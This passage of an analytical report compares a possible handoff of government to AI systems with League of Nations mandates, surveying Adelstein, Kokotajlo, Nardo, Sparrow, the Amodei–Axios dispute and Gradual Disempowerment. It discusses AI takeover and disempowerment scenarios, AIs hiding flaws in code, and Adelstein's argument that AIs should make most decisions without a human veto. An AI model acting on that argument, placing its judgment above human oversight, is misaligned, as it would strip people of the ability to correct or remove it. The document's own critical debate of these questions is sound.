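Matthew Adelstein, who blogs on ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, made a much more detailed case in June 2026, when he was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), he argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, a transfer that people in this debate call a "handoff". He wants these AIs to be "morally reflective", which means they would study ethical questions and change their values when they find good reasons to, rather than simply preserve today's human values.

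He expects such AIs to be more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, while evolution had no such aims in shaping humans. He also expects them to be far more intelligent, which would help with problems such as preventing a small group from destroying civilisation. They would also be able to act sooner during very rapid technological change, when some threats might require decisions faster than any person could make them.

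Adelstein argues for moral reflection on the grounds that a civilisation could easily go wrong. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether it is good to create more people. According to totalism, only the total amount of welfare matters. On "critical-level" views, an extra life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. A universe full of barely happy people could be the best possible outcome on the first view and worse than an empty one on the second. Adelstein also points out that nearly all past societies committed terrible moral errors, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

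If there are objective moral truths, he thinks reflective AIs would probably discover them and create a nearly ideal world. If there are none, he thinks the AIs would find a compromise between the moral views that people would reach after careful thought. If people stay in charge, he expects neither outcome. He guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the ideal world, and the human-run future less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If he is right, keeping people in charge would lose more than 99 per cent of what the future could be worth.

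The case for a handoff depends heavily on that guess. If a human-run future were worth half as much as the ideal one, there would be much less to gain from a handoff, and the danger of choosing the wrong AI would matter more.

Adelstein does not want a handoff now. He sets six conditions:

| Condition | What Adelstein would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from good behaviour when they could misbehave or from study of their inner workings |
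| Philosophical aptitude | Professional philosophers who rate the AIs above the best human philosophers, and good results on philosophy tests |
| No lock-in | Willingness to revise their values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he says current AIs lack |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to people before AIs take over most decisions |
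| Testing | Success with lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period in which people make major decisions in consultation with AIs |

This tests the guardian's fitness, whereas the League's 1931 conditions tested the ward's. Readers of Forethought's newsletter objected that nobody could grade the philosophy part, since people disagree about the right answers. Adelstein replied that people should hand off only if they have good assurance that the AIs can reason well about ethics. His essay suggests getting that assurance partly from philosophers, but they disagree about the questions that matter most to his argument, such as population ethics. If an AI told them they were all wrong, it might be wiser than they are, or it might be mistaken.

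Another reader worried that companies and states could capture every institution an AI ran by rewriting the AI's values in a way that nobody can rewrite a person's. Adelstein answered that an AI serving a corporation's narrow interests would not be virtuous, and so would not qualify. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for the handoff and then alter it. In his essay, Adelstein proposes having an international project build the AIs, or requiring models from several companies to agree before they act. These measures would make capture harder, but someone would have to keep watching the companies after the handoff.

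### Whether people could take power back

Adelstein answers the objection that a handoff would be irreversible by arguing that leaving power with people is also risky, because they have sometimes kept harmful institutions in place for a very long time. If a handoff comes early, he would ideally want a legal process, like a constitutional convention, that lets people "retake the reins". He also wants developers to train AIs to be wary of fixing any values permanently. On a Forethought podcast, he was also presented with the opposite option, which was to "tie ourselves to the mast" and give up the power to reverse the decision.

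A legal right to take back power is useful only if the AIs respect it. One of Adelstein's readers asked an AI system to criticise the essay and posted its objection that no legal mechanism could compel AIs that were vastly more intelligent than people and controlled human infrastructure. The right therefore depends on the AIs' good character, which Adelstein's alignment condition is supposed to guarantee.

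He rejects the cautious alternative in which AIs advise and people decide. He argues that if AIs judge better than people, a human veto will usually replace a good decision with a worse one. Similarly, an amateur who could veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play. People might also ignore the advice they most needed, such as advice to take wild animals' suffering seriously.

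The chess comparison assumes that everyone agrees on the aim. Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, and the result shows who was right. When people disagree with an AI about how to treat wild animals, they may be mistaken, or they may want something different. A veto protects them if they want something different, but it also allows some bad decisions when they are mistaken.

### Trust and decisions

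In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, distinguished two kinds of handoff to AIs. People hand off trust when they put AIs in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the AIs not to. They hand off decisions when AIs choose what to do, either openly or because the people in charge approve whatever the AIs recommend.

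Handoffs of trust and of decisions can both be small. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program hands off some trust, because the AI could hide a security flaw in it. If the programmer also accepts the AI's choices about how to organise the program, he or she hands off some decisions too. At the largest scale, people would have handed off trust once AIs could take over the world if they tried, and decisions once AIs were steering society. Kokotajlo gives the example of a superintelligence that negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee still has to approve the treaty, but its members have learned that the AI always talks them out of their objections.

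Kokotajlo compares the choice to hiring a chief executive for a charity. A candidate might be honest and obey every order from the board, yet have a different attitude to risk and lead the charity in a direction the board never wanted. The board could trust this person and still be wise to keep the big decisions for itself.

He thinks people might reasonably hand off trust to AIs when the alternatives are worse, for example in an arms race that is close to causing a world war. Rival countries might also rely on AIs to enforce an agreement that they would not trust each other to keep. But his group expects powerful organisations to hand off trust too early and decisions too late, so AIs could seize control while people were still slowing down their useful work.

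One reader found the idea of handing off trust imprecise, because a company's employees could destroy the company if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed power to them. But employees have different interests and would find it hard to conspire. Thousands of copies of one AI might coordinate much more easily, so the comparison to employees fits a world with many competing AIs better than one with a single dominant system.

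In August 2026 Cleo Nardo, who writes on AI safety, argued that AIs might return decisions to people after people had handed those decisions to them, which Nardo calls "handback". Nardo expects well-intentioned AIs to be cautious at first. They would probably slow technological progress, interview people about their values and leave choices such as expansion into space until later. They might also find human decision-makers safer in some respects. For example, a thief who steals an AI model can run copies of it to learn how it will react, but nobody can copy and test a person this way. Nardo concludes that handback is likely enough that people should keep their decision-making institutions in the meantime.

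A reader of Nardo's post argued that keeping the institutions would not be enough, because officials who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own, and nobody notices while their comments still sound competent. People would have to keep practising difficult decisions during the years when this seemed most wasteful. Nardo's handback also depends on the AIs being willing, since practised officials and working parliaments would make it easier for people to take power back but would not force an AI to give it up.

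### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies took up the question, which had previously been discussed on blogs. In October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard against the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of society. He said people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a written version of the lecture, appeared on OpenAI's website in November as his personal opinion.

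On 25 November the news site Axios reported on opinion inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Mills also attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others the similar view that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

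The article quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources to people based on what the AIs think makes sense to reward. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

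Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

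Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reported that he too called government by AI a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

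Amodei's main point was that governing society differs from completing a task. He thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. But he also saw reasons to slow down or stop such uses, including severe job losses and AI building its own successors without enough human supervision. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), adds that he thinks people may want to keep doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better, to understand and control what matters to them.

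Axios stood by its report. Its claims about some employees are compatible with Amodei's denial, because he was answering for himself. But the report also presented handing over control as Amodei's own thinking, and the two accounts conflict on government. The remarks that Mills quoted give Axios only limited support, since most of them are about particular kinds of work. The passage on distributing resources is more relevant, because deciding who gets what is a central part of government, but Amodei had described that economy as a possibility and not as his plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address these earlier remarks.

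Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He cited the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. The journalist Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody had voted in the first place for companies to build machines that could replace people.

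Amodei's distinction is more about decisions than trust. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September, according to The Straits Times. Writing each piece of that code is a task, and people still decide what the company does. But if Claude could hide flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss, the company has handed off trust in Kokotajlo's sense. A society could end up at AI's mercy by giving it thousands of such tasks, without ever voting to be governed by it. Amodei's call for human supervision when AI helps to build new AI partly addresses this danger.

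### A kind master is still a master

Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would be people's master even if it treated them well. For that reason, he thinks most participants in this debate are asking the wrong question when they ask whether an AI guardian would treat people well. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which belongs to the republican tradition.

Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the more powerful party can interfere as it pleases, without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. Having this power is enough for domination, even if it is never used. In Pettit's theory, a slave whose kind owner never gives an order is still not free, because he can do as he likes only if the owner allows it. Sparrow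 says the same of a pet that is allowed anywhere in the house.

Laws also interfere with people, but Pettit does not think this interference is always domination. Citizens of a well-ordered democracy can challenge a decision in public, and the government has to answer in terms they can accept. Sparrow stresses that citizens who remain unconvinced must also be able to stop the government and, in the last resort, overthrow it.

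This is why Sparrow is not satisfied with an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. He agrees that AI can be a useful tool for achieving human aims. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Even if it consulted people every day, they could not force it to continue.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of freedom, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have reason to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would find it harder to plan while worrying about how it might respond. He concludes that if research could really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do that research at all.

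The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that Pettit's standard makes republican freedom impossible even in ordinary life, because enough of a person's fellow citizens could always combine to overpower him. Defenders of Pettit can answer that a group that has not formed cannot decide anything, and that its members would first have to overcome their disagreements. A single superintelligence would not have that difficulty. A reader of Adelstein's essay at Forethought made the more practical point that most people have almost no political power today, and might have more say over their own lives under a benevolent emperor. That could well be true, but they would keep this freedom only as long as the emperor or his successor allowed it.

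### An AI that could not want to harm people

Sparrow thinks that people would live at a superintelligence's mercy even if developers could guarantee that it would never want to act against their interests, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, since it seems odd to say that people are at the mercy of something that will never choose to harm them.

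He does accept that people would be free if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design kept it from ever wanting to. So the reply succeeds against him in principle, but he is not sure that a being with fixed limits on its desires would count as genuinely intelligent, and he doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own and they could no longer correct it.

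The last of these doubts is the most serious. Pettit's standard requires power to follow people's interests as they themselves judge them. An AI that could only do what its designers in 2030 considered good for people might overrule everyone who came to disagree. If the designers could still update it, they would hold the power instead, and would rule other people through a very capable AI.

This defence also conflicts with Adelstein's proposal. He wants AIs that revise their values as they learn more, because he thinks it would be terrible to fix any generation's values for ever. An AI whose values can change might one day conclude that people's interests should give way to something more important. Adelstein accepts this possibility because he thinks people should follow moral truths, even strange ones. An AI therefore probably can't meet both Sparrow's requirement and Adelstein's, unless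 developers could fix its respect for human choices and leave its other values open to change.

### Whether better results could outweigh domination

Adelstein responds to worries about lost control by arguing that results matter more. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to better decisions. He notes that people already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and that few object to children being unable to vote. However, voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up to become voters, while people under an AI they could not remove would have no such power, now or later.

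Adelstein's stronger argument concerns digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Citing an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he suggests there could eventually be a quadrillion times as many of them as there are humans. If AIs were more likely than people to protect them, a handoff might benefit billions of beings for every person who lost a say. If digital minds could vote, they would outnumber human voters so heavily that a handoff would follow from ordinary democratic principles. Adelstein would let people keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

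Nobody knows whether digital minds can be conscious, but in Adelstein's calculation even a small probability that they can outweighs other considerations, because so many of them could exist. The same reasoning could justify almost any treatment of living people for the sake of beings that do not yet exist, which is a reason to distrust it as a guide to who should rule. It also does not show that handing over power is the best way to protect digital minds. People could pass laws against mistreating them, although Adelstein doubts they would care enough to do so.

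People alive today are promised more familiar benefits, namely cures for diseases, safer transport and greater wealth. Sparrow replies that such benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" to be worth the loss of freedom. Amodei's distinction suggests that people could have many of these benefits by letting AI do particular tasks without giving it authority to govern. Sparrow's objection would still apply if the AI doing those tasks were powerful enough to take over whenever it chose.

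He accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but writes that they should see this as a threat, not a promise. Kokotajlo's arms race on the edge of world war is a plausible example. In that case, the people deciding that no better option remained would probably be a few politicians and company heads, some of whom had helped start the race.

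## Whether AI guardianship would resemble a mandate

Some writers on AI draw comparisons with colonial history. Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, likens people today to the Aztecs and the Māori just before Europeans arrived. He asks whether people would accept even a benevolent AI ruler's solutions as legitimate, and warns that an AI with the maternal instincts Hinton proposed might practise "benign colonialism". His example is the boarding schools in Canada and Australia that tried to replace Indigenous children's culture with a Western one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, compare a possible future for human culture to that of Indigenous cultures in North America today, which have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but little influence in the states around them.

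Neither Lobo's comparison nor Kulveit's concerns the League's mandates, so the parallels between AI and particular mandated territories are this report's own. An AI guardian here means a system, or group of systems, that makes most major decisions for people and that people could not overpower.

### Seven points of comparison

| Question | Mandates | An AI guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the ward unfit? | The victors of 1918 | Some members of the ward, or nobody |
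| Who appoints the guardian? | The main Allied powers, mostly choosing themselves | Companies, governments or voters |
| What does the guardian stand to gain? | Land, bases, cheap phosphate, prestige | Possibly nothing, though its owners might gain a great deal |
| Who supervises, and with what information? | The Commission, mainly with the guardian's own reports | People or other AIs, perhaps with records that the guardian produces |
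| How does the ward make itself heard? | Written petitions, which inhabitants had to send through the guardian | Possibly by speaking to the guardian directly, with no power to make it comply |
| What is the test for release? | Five conditions, applied in full only to Iraq | Most proposals have none |
| Is there a deadline? | Not in any mandate | Not in most proposals, but people could set one beforehand |

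The judgement that humans need AI guardians would come from humans themselves, whereas in 1919 outsiders declared other peoples unfit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It argues that it will be reasonable to see human decision-making as inefficient or a security risk, and adds, "Imagine letting a 10 year old make big decisions!" The comparison with a child is an old one, but here the writer belongs to the group being compared. That makes it less self-serving than Smuts's remark about "barbarians", though it doesn't give the writer authority to speak for everyone else.

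An AI guardianship might begin without anyone declaring it. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors do, until people can no longer steer society as a whole. Such a guardianship would have no founding document and no starting date. The mandates had Article 22, which was vague but gave petitioners a text to quote and the Commission a reason to ask questions.

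If a few company heads or politicians chose the guardian, most people would be in the position of the Syrians in 1919, whose preferences had no visible effect. If voters chose an AI administration over real alternatives, their position would be closer to that of the voters who kept the northern British Cameroons under trusteeship in 1959. But their grandchildren would live under an AI administration they had not chosen and might be unable to leave.

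AI guardians could be harder to supervise than the mandatory powers were. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review meaningfully, and that any review may depend on more AI. They propose measures that do not rely on the AI's own explanations, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Rappard wanted death rates for the same reason. The reliability of such figures depends on who collects them, as Belgium's population estimates for Ruanda-Urundi showed. But AI systems can keep a complete log of what they do, which no district officer did. A supervisor with direct access to those logs, and independent help in reading them, would know far more than the Commission did.

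An AI guardian could also hear its wards better, since it could listen directly to every person in his or her own language. But what the guardian does with the answers matters more. The computer scientist Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the last memoir, the humans have stopped asking the ants about matters the ants cannot understand. Instead, a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand.

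The humans in that story are sincere and cannot think of a better method, but the ants have no way to reject the answer. Officials in South West Africa and Samoa did something similar, with much less excuse, when they treated protest as a misunderstanding that agitators had encouraged. Lobo thinks the conflict is unavoidable, because a wish for self-determination is by definition a challenge to a guardian's care. An AI that consults people every day would still resemble a mandatory if it interpreted "no" as evidence about their deeper wishes instead of as a refusal.

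### The 1931 conditions applied to humanity

Suppose people hand the work of government to AI systems, and thirty years later an outside body applies the Commission's five conditions to humanity, with the whole world as the territory.

| Condition | Humanity after thirty years of AI administration | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| A settled government and a working administration | Parliaments may still meet, but AI runs the hospitals, power grids and tax offices, and few people have ever done so | Not met, unless officials kept practising |
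| Territorial integrity and political independence | People could not resist the guardian or a rival AI | Not met, unless an AI protected them |
| Public peace throughout the territory | AI has kept the peace, so nobody knows whether old wars would resume | Unknown |
| Adequate finances | Nearly all revenue comes from work that AI does | Met only if people own that work's proceeds or can tax them |
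| Equal and regular justice | AI has drafted laws that people cannot apply without its help | Not met until people simplify the law |

Humanity would fail the test of readiness for independence partly because of the guardianship itself. People would lack experienced officials because AI had done their work, and they would lack usable laws because AI had written them. Penha Garcia's version of the test would be even harder to pass. As Bentwich reports it, that version chiefly required that a capable government had already held authority for some time, with the support of most of the population, and had proved that it could govern. Iraq had had its own ministries for ten years. A people under direct administration has no such record and can acquire one only by governing.

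Humanity today would not pass either. There are wars in several regions, and many courts do not give equal justice to all. Someone could therefore cite the same list to argue for starting an AI guardianship or for prolonging one.

The second condition causes the most difficulty because it depends on the strength of others. Article 22 referred to peoples who could not stand by themselves "under the strenuous conditions of the modern world", and stronger states largely created those conditions. Still, those states grew stronger slowly enough for others to catch up, and a new state could buy the same rifles and aircraft. If AI systems set the standard and keep improving, people could become healthier, better educated and better governed every decade but still fall further behind, and so might never meet the condition.

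The guardian might also control whether people could catch up. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on a future in which AIs keep humanity alive but hold nearly all the power, points out that matter and computing power are limited. If humanity received only a small share, no one could ever reach the level of the strongest AIs, however pleasant life was. The guardian would then set the standard for independence and also limit how far people could develop toward it.

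One way to avoid this problem is to read "stand alone" more generously. Bentwich records that Lugard thought a liberal interpretation wisest, because a young state might best complete its development as an independent state, even if it needed some outside help for a time. The Commission accepted such help when it counted the League and the British alliance towards Iraq's defence. By that standard, humanity could count as standing alone while using AI doctors, engineers and even soldiers, provided that people directed them.

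Another way is to fix the standard on the day of the handover. People governed themselves before it, often badly, so they would have to show only that they could do as well again. The standard could not then rise during the guardianship, but people would have to preserve their skills and institutions throughout it. The United Nations chose a third way in 1960, when it made a people's wish for independence enough. That rule would suit humanity best, since no examiner could postpone its freedom, but it would not make humanity safe afterwards. Humanity would still live beside a much stronger power, as Iraq lived with British air bases, and by Sparrow's standard it would not be free unless it could restrain that power.

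### What would push an AI guardian out

Cost, revolt, rival powers and public opinion at home did far more than any examination to persuade or force guardians to leave. All four depended on the guardian's need for people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about that need.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. States need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator can't ignore the population entirely. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. It is easy to overlook how much this need protects people, because no society has ever run without human labour.

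Their best evidence for what happens when a state needs its citizens less is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income. It needs little tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it has less reason to listen to anyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and could detect a protest before it began.

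The state could share out the wealth that AI produces as a remedy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

Britain left Iraq partly to save money and partly, as the Toynbee Prize Foundation notes, because League oversight had become a burden. An AI guardian would not have to recruit soldiers or pay pensions, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that keeping humanity alive and well would take only a tiny part of a superintelligence's resources. That is good for humanity's survival, but it also means the guardian would have little financial reason to give up control.

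*Revolt* is more disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He argues that they include the feedback that increases AI's influence but omit the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters used collective bargaining and a strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance as skilled professionals lose work, and thinks society could split between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced.

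He admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that present protests are too small to stop AI. His objection is strongest for the years before a handover, because a strike works while employers still need workers, and a revolt has a better chance while soldiers may change sides. The objection gives good reason to doubt that people would drift quietly into guardianship, but much less reason to think they could end it after AI had taken over the factories and the army. A divided society might also help the guardian, as recruiting Assyrians helped Britain control Iraq.

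Public opinion in the guardians' home countries mattered, as in New Zealand's election of 1935, because the people there were not under guardianship themselves. If AI governed all of humanity, there would be no such separate public. The staff, shareholders and voters who might object on the wards' behalf would also be wards.

This changes if some people stay in charge of the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers that much more likely, accepting that most people could lose their influence but not that everyone would. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might keep wages low, or governments could tax them heavily. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would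 have strong reason to act on the answer. The paper guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The reply is persuasive about the few dozen people, provided their advisers are truthful. It gives everyone else little reassurance, because rule by a small group through AI would resemble a mandate more closely than rule by AI would. The guardians would again be people with interests of their own. They would also need their wards less than Australia needed Nauru's miners or France needed its African conscripts.

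The same notes argue that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, with AI's help. But Kulveit and colleagues think the process could weaken the means by which societies correct mistakes. The notes also describe a future in which this happens. About twenty companies compete to sell AI, customers come to prefer systems that flatter them, and people treat warnings as attacks on their status. The notes' author found this version of the argument more convincing than expected.

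### Whether several AI guardians would check one another

Rivalry between powers is the remaining source of pressure on guardians, and it could continue under AI guardians if several systems shared power. Germany, which had no colonies left, pressed the League for strict supervision, and Italy questioned Britain's terms in Iraq while seeking a share of the oil. Both exposed the guardians' conduct, but for their own ends.

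Several AIs could expose one another's faults faster than governments did under the mandate system. An AI with no part in governing people might have a motive to criticise the one that did, as Germany, which held no mandates, had a motive to criticise the powers that held them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is also optimistic about cooperation among the states and companies that lead in AI, because they are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI could help them reach and keep agreements.

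Agreement among guardians does not necessarily help the ward. The Allied leaders were cooperating when they divided up Germany's colonies. Kulveit and colleagues describe the ways states, markets and culture influence one another as "agnostic to human values". A state can restrain a harmful industry, but tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Competition may also do direct harm, since a country that insists on human generals and officials could lose ground to one that does not.

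Giving everyone a loyal AI representative might not solve this. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might compete to make threats they could not take back. The less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless. The author was unsure of the outcome and thought it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Nobody has evidence on that yet for systems far more capable than people.

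One kind of rivalry between AIs might help humanity directly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that early AIs could be unsure of the aims of more capable successors, and wary enough that they might manage to halt the development of those successors for a long time. A halt would stop the standard for "standing alone" from rising. A reader called this unlikely and expected any advanced AI to want faster progress. Even if the halt happened, the AIs would have imposed it to protect themselves, and they could lift it without asking people.

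A rival power helped the inhabitants of a mandate most when it was strong enough to interfere but did not stay to replace the guardian, as with Britain in Syria in 1945. Rival AIs would help in the same way only if people could give some of them power over the guardian and ensure that they had nothing to gain from replacing it. AIs trained by similar methods might also share the same faults and so miss one another's mistakes.

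### Where the comparison favours AI

In principle, the League of Nations required mandatories to maintain "an entirely disinterested attitude" and not to exploit the territories for their own profit. An AI might do this in practice. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to make people suffer in the course of using them. It would differ in this from conquerors, and from farmers who keep animals in poor conditions for meat. If that is right, AI guardianship would lack the motive behind the mining of Nauru and the seizure of land in South West Africa.

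The argument assumes that the AI cares at least slightly about people. The essay makes a comparison with humans, who would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it required almost no sacrifice. Indifferent AIs could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People whose work and money meant nothing to the guardian would also lose a means of protest, because they could not put pressure on it as the Mau could, by boycotting officials and withholding taxes.

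With an AI guardian, the gap in ability might also be real. Officials in 1919 largely asserted that other peoples could not govern themselves, and sometimes their own evidence contradicted them, as Massey's did about Samoa. People could test an AI before appointing it, on problems whose answers they can check, and might find that it planned hospitals or prevented epidemics far better than they could. That would be an honest reason, of a kind a mandatory could seldom offer, to give the AI that work and to take its advice seriously on much else.

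Even a real gap in ability between AI and people would not prove that people need a guardian, since adults are not placed under guardianship merely because someone else is wiser. The gap would also make it harder for people to judge the guardian's work. Conitzer argues that if AI were to people as people are to ants, people might be unable to give it sensible instructions, because they would lack the concepts to understand its options. He suspects that many researchers who hope to align AI with human wishes have a smaller gap in mind.

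The greatest advantage of AI guardianship over a mandate is that people could write the terms first. In 1919 the guardians drafted their own mandates without the inhabitants. Before handing over power, people could reserve some decisions for themselves, require open records, keep human officials practised at governing, and make the AI's authority expire unless voters renewed it. They could also try to build the guardian so that it wanted to keep these terms, whereas no treaty could make Britain or South Africa want to keep theirs. If developers succeeded, ending the guardianship would not depend on a court, a revolt or a rival power, and the absence of outside pressure would matter much less.

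If they failed, the terms would have no force once the AI was strong enough to ignore them. The drafters might also be a few companies or governments, and then most people would have had no more say than the inhabitants had in 1919. Conitzer's memoirs show how hard it is to write rules for a much more capable servant. In one, humans serving ants may take only actions the ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies die. In another, the humans may not alter the anthill but are otherwise free, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect it.

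Rules about when a guardian should leave are easier to write than rules about how it should behave, because people can set a date or count votes without understanding everything an AI does. Somaliland's deadline held because Italy could not extend it alone. An AI's authority could also end on a fixed date, provided that the AI could not change the date and people still had institutions able to take over.
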